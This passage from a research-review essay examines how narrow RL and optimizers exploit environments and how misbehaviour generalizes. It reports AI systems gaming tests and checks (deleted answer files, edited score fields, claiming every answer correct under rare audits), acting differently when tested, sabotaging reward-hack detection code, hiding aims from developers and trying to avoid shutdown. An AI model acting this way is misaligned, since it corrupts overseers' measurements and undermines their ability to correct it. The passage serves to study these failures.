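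With only four environments, many other properties would also fit that ranking, so the researchers changed one property directly. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a remark that the wall is blue. Total success in the unfamiliar environments rose in all six settings they tried, by 6 to 33 percent relative to its previous level. This is better evidence than the ranking that richer observations help, although most of the earlier loss remained. The model trained in the household now succeeded in the shop 23.8 percent of the time, well below the original 34.4 percent.

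These losses seem to conflict with Huan and colleagues' finding that RL left other skills intact. One explanation is that the shopping skill was not well established. The original model almost never succeeded in the shop, and its success rate reached 34.4 percent after only 20 steps of RL. In a second set of runs, the model first went through SFT on material from the shop, the household and the laboratory, and its shopping then declined much less. After training on Sokoban, its success rate in the shop fell from 38.3 to 34.0 percent, compared with a fall from 34.4 to 15.0 percent without the SFT.

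But the SFT also made success at Sokoban, which was not in its data, easier to lose. Training in the shop after the SFT cut the Sokoban success rate from 14.1 to 9.0 percent, whereas without the SFT, the same training had left it at about 12.5 percent.

The order of training can also matter. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, one after another in different orders. After training on science alone, the model scored 38.3 percent on GPQA. Adding mathematics afterwards cut this to 25.4 percent, close to chance on its four-option questions. With mathematics first and science second, the model scored 40.8 percent.

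Mixing the domains in a single run avoided most of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 40.0 on science and 95.4 on logic, compared with 38.3 and 88.1 for models trained on only one of the three. Training on one domain after another can therefore destroy skills that a model would have kept if it had trained on the same examples shuffled together.

### New skills or existing ones?

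There are two competing explanations for the gains. The first is that narrow RL teaches the model new skills general enough to work in other domains. Xie and colleagues favour this view and suggest that games build basic abilities such as spatial reasoning and planning ahead. The second is that the model acquired the skills in pretraining, and RL makes it use them more reliably.

One way to separate these accounts is to give the model many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

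1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in a hundred attempts about 87 percent of the time. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 50 percent, the hundred-attempt score can rise by only 13 points, because the model could already solve the problem and now does so more often. If the original model still fails after thousands of attempts and the trained one succeeds, RL has probably added a new ability. This test works badly for multiple-choice questions, where enough guesses will always succeed.

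Even with three attempts per problem, average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once can favor different models. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' results, the game-trained model had the higher average accuracy, but the mathematics-trained model solved 74.7 percent of problems at least once, against 74.2 percent for the game-trained model. That difference is too small to establish which model can solve more problems, but it gives no sign that training on games helped the model solve a wider range of problems than training on mathematics did.

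Another test compares domains that are common in pretraining data with domains that are rare. If RL mostly brings out existing skills, almost any training should help in the common domains, while the rare ones should need their own training. Yang and colleagues' results fit this prediction well. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added on each test.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
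|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. They probably didn't teach it algebra or geometry, but they may well have taught it to reason carefully with the algebra and geometry it had already learned. Logic training raised the model's score on logic from 21 to 98 percent, and no other training improved that score much.

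The science gains from training on mathematics or logic should be read more cautiously, because they may only reflect the model starting to give answers in the required form. Its score rose from about 10 percent, well below what guessing would give, to only 20 to 22 percent.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. RL in other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, but logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training of their own. The researchers also found evidence against the view that RL never adds anything: it could improve results when models were allowed many attempts, especially on complex tasks that pretraining data rarely covers.

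The same training should also affect models differently if their pretraining differs. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same kinds of algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5 to 58.2, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from 45.1 to 46.2 despite training for more steps. Their similar starting scores gave little indication of how differently they would respond to the training. Pretraining is the most obvious explanation, though the models differ in other ways too.

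A last test makes the reward meaningless. Earlier researchers had found that RL could improve mathematics even when the rewarded answers were random, which would be very strong evidence that the training taught nothing new. When Xie and colleagues rewarded the model for matching random moves in Snake, the benefit nearly vanished. The average over three groups of benchmarks went from 49.1 to 49.4, compared with 62.3 when the rewarded moves were good. So the model did need to learn something about playing well, but what it learned could still be a way of using skills it already had, such as reading positions off an image carefully before answering.

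The second account explains more of the broad transfer. Mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, improves after training on almost any domain. The skills most likely to be new, such as solving knights-and-knaves problems, mostly don't transfer to other domains. Both accounts could still be partly right, because a general habit, such as checking a step or predicting a result before acting, may be partly new but useful only when combined with knowledge the model already had.

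None of these studies varied the pretraining, so they can't establish whether the broad transfer comes from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining from those of overlapping knowledge or the training process. A more direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, but with the mathematics removed for one of them, and then train both on logic problems. If only the model pretrained on mathematics then improved at mathematics, that would show that the breadth comes from pretraining.

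If narrow RL itself creates general skills, even the parcel company's program trained from scratch in a simulator might develop some of them with enough practice. If RL mainly brings out skills learned in pretraining, only the version built on a language model has other skills that practice with routes could bring out. In that case, the company couldn't judge what that version can do from the delivery records used to fine-tune it. The company would learn more by testing the original language model, with hints and many attempts, on tasks like writing a persuasive letter or renting a server.

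## Have narrow optimizers exploited things their designers left out of the task?

Yes, and some of the clearest cases involve systems with no general knowledge. Searches over electronic circuits and simple game players have used nearby computers, faults in simulators and other programs, none of which the designers meant to include in the task. What a case implies for narrow AI depends partly on what the system knew, whether the outside resource was present during training, and whether the strategy would work elsewhere.

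### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it gradually through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell gave the algorithm ten transistors and no capacitors.

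The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any pattern. For each candidate circuit, the algorithm set the switches, measured the real output and calculated a score. It then bred the next generation from the candidates that scored best. The score was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* is its average frequency. *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement lasted 2 milliseconds. The constant *k* was set so that the second term equaled 3 for a perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz. The term would equal 2 for a signal that averaged 25 kHz but varied between 20 and 30 kHz.

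Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and early runs that rewarded only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore included the term *a*, which gave some credit for any output, even noise, so that evolution had a starting point.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were using the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals held steady for the 2 milliseconds needed to score well.

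Selection could reach this result in small steps, without the circuit or the algorithm needing to represent a computer or a radio wave. A circuit that amplifies noise scores slightly better than a silent one, so amplifiers spread through the population. An amplifier whose wiring happens to pick up a steady signal then scores much better.

Other circuits also came to depend on equipment in the laboratory. One used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer has to decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit. The programmer would not have included the PCs, just as the delivery program's simulator does not include the next depot.

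### How closely did evolved circuits depend on their surroundings?

A few years earlier, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) described a circuit evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. It used 100 logic cells in a corner of a programmable chip and had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

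Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit depended somewhat on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range the chip had experienced during evolution, but developed small faults when Thompson took it beyond that range by warming it with a light bulb or opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded it onto a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population was within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new area, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

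Thompson did not try a second chip in that paper, but a paper by other researchers, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), reports that the frequencies of evolved oscillators depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. Harding, Miller and Rietman, in *Evolution in Materio*, describe the change from one chip to another as slight.

The 1999 oscillators also exploited the way the experimenters measured them. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the sampling made look like the target. Layzell's equipment prevented this by converting frequency directly to a voltage, and evolution produced the radio instead.

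Thompson suggested evolving each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures. That should remove tricks that depend on one chip or one room, but not tricks that work everywhere. For example, if every depot has a manager who responds to urgent marks, training the delivery program in ten depots would teach it to alarm managers more reliably.

### Faults and helpers inside games

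Simulators also contain things their designers overlooked. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which RL agents each controlled one unit in small StarCraft II battles. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. The reward rose, and the researchers at first thought the agents were learning to fight.

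In a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, the hiders first grabbed a wall and ran away with it forever, because the playing area had no edge. After the researchers added boundaries, the hiders learned to push ramps through the outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

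A more elaborate exploit occurred in NetHack, where researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, which was unprecedented, but it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold and ate it, which made its own character hallucinate. Monsters then appeared to change shape at every step, and when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked the result counted this as success.

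Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The new agent also received rewards from a model that had learned from a language model what counts as progress in NetHack, and the researchers suspect that this made the agent explore more deeply. If so, the language model's broad knowledge helped the agent find the exploit, even though the agent itself had no such knowledge. An environment may therefore seem free of exploits only because the methods tried so far were too weak to find them. The parcel company would have to repeat its safety tests whenever it improved the training method, even if the reward and the simulator stayed the same.

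Two cases in an older collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), come closer to attacking the software that runs or scores a task. In a student competition in tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, one evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In another project, an algorithm evolved programs to produce output that matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and with them missing, the test gave it and all its rivals perfect scores.

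| Case | What the system needed to know | What was present in training | Where else the trick would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Nothing | PCs in the room | Near a similar steady signal |
| StarCraft II | That leaving the area tends to pay | The built-in AI | Where leaving the area has the same effect |
| Hide-and-seek | Which movements pay | The simulator's faults | In simulators with the same faults |
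| NetHack | That eating a yellow mold tends to pay | The flawed check | Where the check has the same flaw |
| Tic-tac-toe | Nothing about memory | Opponents that could crash | Against programs that enlarge the board without limit |
| Deleted answer files | Nothing about scoring | Files the program could delete | Where missing files earn full marks |

In every case, the system exploited something that was present during training and affected the score, so selection alone can explain the result. Most of the tricks would fail if the setting changed slightly, but crashing an opponent and deleting the answers would work more widely because many programs share those weaknesses.

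Selection can even produce what looks like deception in programs that have no understanding of what their designer wants. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. After he varied the inputs, they only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so many passed the test by luck.

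Designers can prevent some exploits by limiting the actions available to the system. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned through RL to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a dangerous strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from its available actions and trained it again, and it still controlled the plasma. This worked because the engineers knew which coils were dangerous, whereas Layzell could hardly have known in advance to exclude the soldering iron.

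### What collections of anecdotes leave out

Researchers sought out these stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people who had told them such stories before.

A collection like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. People don't submit stories about agents that learned to play StarCraft in the ordinary way, which makes exploits look more common. Underreporting makes them look less common, since researchers often fix an exploit without mentioning it, and some exploits must go unnoticed. Neither collection gives a way to estimate the size of either error.

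Dharna and colleagues overstate their conclusion that a system able to reach its goal by leaving its sandbox "will do so". Their own NetHack case is a counterexample, because the earlier algorithms could have used the exploit but did not find it. Layzell's experiment at least gives results for all its runs, and half of them produced the oscillator he had asked for, although the PCs were present in every run.

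A narrow optimizer is probably much more likely to find a strategy if it can get there by small improvements. Thompson's first attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slight improvements didn't raise it. Most long strategies outside a narrow system's domain are hard to find for the same reason.

### Can a recommender gain by changing its users?

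Commercial systems often learn from live data, so their training includes real people. Suppose a news service scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks, and the recommender is 90 percent accurate for half of the readers and 60 percent for the other half, for an average of 75 percent. If it drives the second group away, its accuracy rises to 90 percent even though it predicts no one's clicks any better. It could also make the remaining readers' interests more predictable. A recommender scored on engagement could similarly raise its score by changing its users so that they click more.

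In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner would take advantage of its influence on the data it receives. They distinguish between incentives that exist and incentives that the training method reveals to the learner. An incentive stays hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, however long it trains.

In their simplest test, a learner guesses two random numbers, both of which average zero. The best honest guess is zero for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number has a variance of 1, a guess of just over 0.5 raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, while the second number's error falls from its variance, σ², to zero. Cheating therefore lowers the total error in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

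Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed this test. Gradient descent adjusts each guess to reduce the present error, so the benefit in the next round never affects the adjustment. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to guess high has smaller errors by the time of the comparison, so the method copies it. Learners could then fail the test at high rates, although the task and the error measure had not changed.

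Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. It also changed the user base more for the same level of performance. One remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

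The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how easily real users change. Its result about selection over longer periods is more useful, because a company that tries several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something much like population-based training by hand. The company can end up keeping a version that changes its users even if no version plans to change them.

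Field evidence is much weaker, partly because a recommender can change its users' tastes while learning about them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted one category of content. Users' responses during the boost can enter the system's training data and affect what it recommends afterwards. If people keep seeing more of that category, the boost may have changed their tastes or only revealed a taste the recommender had underestimated.

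*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their preferences, whereas earlier models assumed that users accept whatever they see. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to what would have happened under a baseline system. Because preferences are hard to observe, the paper suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation.

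The same comparison could provide the missing field evidence. A platform could randomly assign users to two recommenders, one trained for immediate clicks and the other selected for engagement over several months. Later it would offer everyone the same list of articles. If the two groups chose differently, the recommenders had changed them. A larger change from the second recommender would suggest that selecting for longer-term engagement had favored changing users. None of the works above reports a test like this on a deployed system.

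### Pricing programs that keep prices high

The one action a pricing algorithm is supposed to take, setting prices, also influences other sellers. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues published a simulation in which two programs learned, without communicating, to charge far more than competition would allow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) and examined what the programs had learned.

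Each program sells a similar product that costs 1 to make, and chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, the first seller's sales are

*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1).

At the competitive price of about 1.47, each seller earns about 0.22 and neither can gain by changing its price alone. At 1.925, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns about 0.34. But if one seller then cuts its price to 1.65, it earns 0.41 for that round, while its rival's profit falls to about 0.19. The difficulty in any price-fixing arrangement is keeping the partners from undercutting each other like this.

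The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Each situation is the last pair of prices, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. It contains nothing about customers, cartels or competition law. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs, and the average price settled at roughly 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

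Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to the programs punishing each other for price cuts. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the rival respond this way in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs. They then turned learning off and looked for evidence that the response was a punishment.

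They didn't find it. When they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its price just as it had after an undercut. In 914 pairs, the two programs ended up in the same pattern of prices whatever prices they started from, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance. A one-round price cut usually wasn't profitable, but the best possible departure from the pattern would have raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent, and the high prices lasted because neither program tried it.

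The strategy also depended on the partner each program had trained with, much as Thompson's circuit depended on the chip it evolved on. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, with learning still off, the margin above the competitive price fell by 80 percent. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites an earlier study with a similar result.

The audit seems convincing about these Q-learning programs, though the researchers used a fixed training length with regular restarts and repeated the audit under conditions closer to the original on only five pairs. More advanced programs may learn a more stable strategy. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, a newer class of algorithms reached high prices much faster, and neither program could have gained by changing only its own strategy.

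Pricing programs can arrive at high prices without a strategy, by profiting from a statistical error that both sellers make. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices among sellers that repeatedly fit a mistaken model of demand and charge the price that is optimal under that model. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a comparison in which Q-learning programs reached competitive prices when they were told what every price would have earned, but charged more when they were told only what their chosen price earned.

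The field evidence is better for pricing than for recommendation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in local German petrol markets with two stations, profit margins rose where both stations adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* adds that the margins rose gradually, which may mean the programs were learning. There is also evidence of repricing on Amazon that looks like tacit collusion.

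The German pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone, since that should also help a station whose rival has no software. But we can't tell from margins what the programs had learned, because punishment of rivals, shared mistakes and software designed to avoid price wars could all raise margins. The evidence that pricing software can raise prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discovers how to punish a rival.

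Further learning can repair a strategy that depends on one partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs and left learning on, the extra profit first fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the possible gain, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Thompson's circuits recovered similarly on their new part of the chip. The parcel company could test for this dependence by turning off learning in its live-trained program and moving it to another depot. If punctuality fell sharply, the program had probably relied on something local, such as one easily alarmed manager. Passing the test once would offer little protection if the program then resumed learning at the new depot, because it could learn what alarms the manager there.

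## Does misbehaviour learned in one task spread to others?

Language models can carry what they learn in a narrow task over to other tasks. By contrast, Layzell's radio circuits worked only near a steady signal, and most of the exploits that game-playing agents have found would fail in another game. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each one, a user asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it.

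The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what developers and users want. Some recommended fraud, and others said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is probably a fairer estimate.

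In control experiments, a copy trained on secure code stayed aligned, so programming data alone doesn't cause the misalignment. A copy trained on insecure code also stayed aligned when the user in the training examples had requested that code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the effect must depend on what the exchange implies about the assistant's intentions. Another copy, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them than the original insecure-code model did, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

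The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5 percent of the time. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 percent of the time. The misalignment can also be hidden. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present.

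### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on examples of unrequested insecure code could learn a narrow rule, to leave security holes when someone asks for code, or a broad trait, something like being willing to harm the user. Every example is consistent with both. The leading explanation is that the trait is easier to learn because pretraining has already given the model a representation of malicious characters, which fine-tuning only has to strengthen. The narrow rule needs a similar change plus a condition that confines it to code.

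*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports a representation of this kind. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

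Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and tried to produce one that gave bad advice only about medicine. This worked when they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned again. The generally misaligned model also fitted the training data better than the narrow one for the same size of change to the weights, and random changes to the weights affected it less.

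Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They also tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere, and none of the successful runs produced one. But the misalignment varies across questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps to predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

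This evidence is good, though most of it concerns data that implies malice. Dispatchers' routes used to fine-tune a delivery model would not imply malice. The parcel company would have more reason to worry if its dispatchers had routinely dumped rural parcels to protect their punctuality figures, because a model that learned to reproduce those routes might also learn something about the kind of employee who writes them.

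The company could look for such a change inside the network. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues show that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. But the company already knows what the training was about, and would still need to find out whether the model has become less trustworthy.

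### When the narrow lesson is cheating

Developers are more likely to train a model with scores it can cheat than to train it on insecure code by accident. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as packing a text with the words that a simple scoring method counts. The models then cheated in new settings, preferring less knowledgeable graders and writing generous scoring rules for themselves. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring, including fantasising about dictatorship and trying to avoid shutdown.

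In both experiments, the model imitated bad examples that researchers had written. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is more realistic, because the model learned to cheat through RL. Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reports success. They then trained it with RL on real tasks from Anthropic's training that could be cheated in these ways.

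Once the model had learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour also became more common in tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. It also cooperated with imaginary hackers and reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers. Training had not rewarded any of this behaviour. However, the documents made the tricks much easier to find, so the study is better evidence about the effects of learning to cheat than about how often models begin to cheat.

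After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent. Three other changes worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model in its RL instructions that cheating is acceptable on this task, which the researchers call inoculation prompting. With such a prompt, the model still cheated on nearly every task that allowed it, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

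Inoculation fits the security-class control. In both cases, the model produces the same output in a context where the user wants it, so the output is no longer evidence of a malicious character. Inoculation doesn't remove the risk entirely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculated models still generalized badly. Inoculation also doesn't stop the model from cheating.

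Exploits can also transfer to other exploits. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues with four games that each contained a loophole:

- Harmful requests came in one writing style during tests and in another outside them, and models learned to be safe only in the style of the tests.
- Models graded their own answers under occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to claim that every answer was right.
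- The score for a summary counted overlapping words, and capable models wrote summaries that scored well and read badly.
- Models submitted code in a file that also held a field for the score, and learned to change the field.

Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others or discovered them sooner. Training a second model on the outputs of a cheating one also made the second model cheat more. IBM Research compares the exploits to general skills and distinguishes them from standard reward hacking because they can arise even when the reward is correct. That distinction is hard to maintain for the summaries, because their reward was based on counting words and was a poor one. The account also reports that exploits transfer but not by how much, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to edit a score field is slightly or greatly more likely to lie about its answers.

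### Goals that fit the training equally well

A system can also pursue an unintended goal even if nothing in its training resembled misconduct. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent that heads for red things instead of doors is another example.

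Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals depend on an agent's training history. They trained agents to walk through small mazes to an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object, and another 96 trained on two, one after the other. The researchers then put each agent into mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

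Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so they might have wandered at random. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A scores 2 higher than B, for example, the agent should choose A 88 percent of the time. Scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

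The agents usually favoured shape over colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent developed a much weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's final goals.

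These were small networks in mazes with a few dozen objects, and language models may not follow the same pattern. If they do, what the parcel company's model learns in its last stage of training depends partly on the earlier stages. Suppose the model first learned programming from an automated check of its answers and then learned routing from an automated punctuality score. Both stages reward a high mark from a program, so the delivery training could strengthen the goal of getting high marks and weaken any concern for parcels.

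### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Many language models train on tasks where an automated grader scores their outputs, so doing the task well and satisfying the grader usually require the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from simply earning reward, which Q-learning pricing programs do using only a table. It also differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model may do exactly what its developers wanted as long as the grader rewards it.

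To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If both copies behave alike, their beliefs about the grader make no difference.

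The researchers applied this method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long RL run that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. It became honest when they led it to believe that the grader preferred honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected to earn reward.

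A second experiment makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learn more from documents of any kind. Its documents described conflicting preferences about harmless points of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Some set the grader against users or developers, and others set users against developers. Across 14 evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader generally rose during RL, while choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

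Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, although the test tasks were new to that version. This helps to explain how cheating could spread between tasks. The model may learn to predict what the grader will accept, which is useful in any graded task.

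The rise during RL comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran a smaller test of the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no effect. Both results can be right, since the models and their training differ in many ways, but they show that not all RL with automated grading produces a reward-seeker.

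### Which traits does RL spread?

RL can strengthen a trait that its reward ignores. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Soubki, Tan and Cranmer describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. Here the population consists of the outputs a model might produce. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

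Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

The covariance measures how much the update favours outputs that have the trait. The other term measures changes in the trait score of a given output, and is zero for any trait that can be determined from the text alone. Suppose 20 percent of a delivery model's reports exaggerate a shortage of vans, and an update makes each of these reports 1.5 times as likely and the others 0.875 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so exaggeration rises to 30 percent. This can happen even if the reward didn't depend on the reports, as long as the model tended to exaggerate on days when it also planned good routes.

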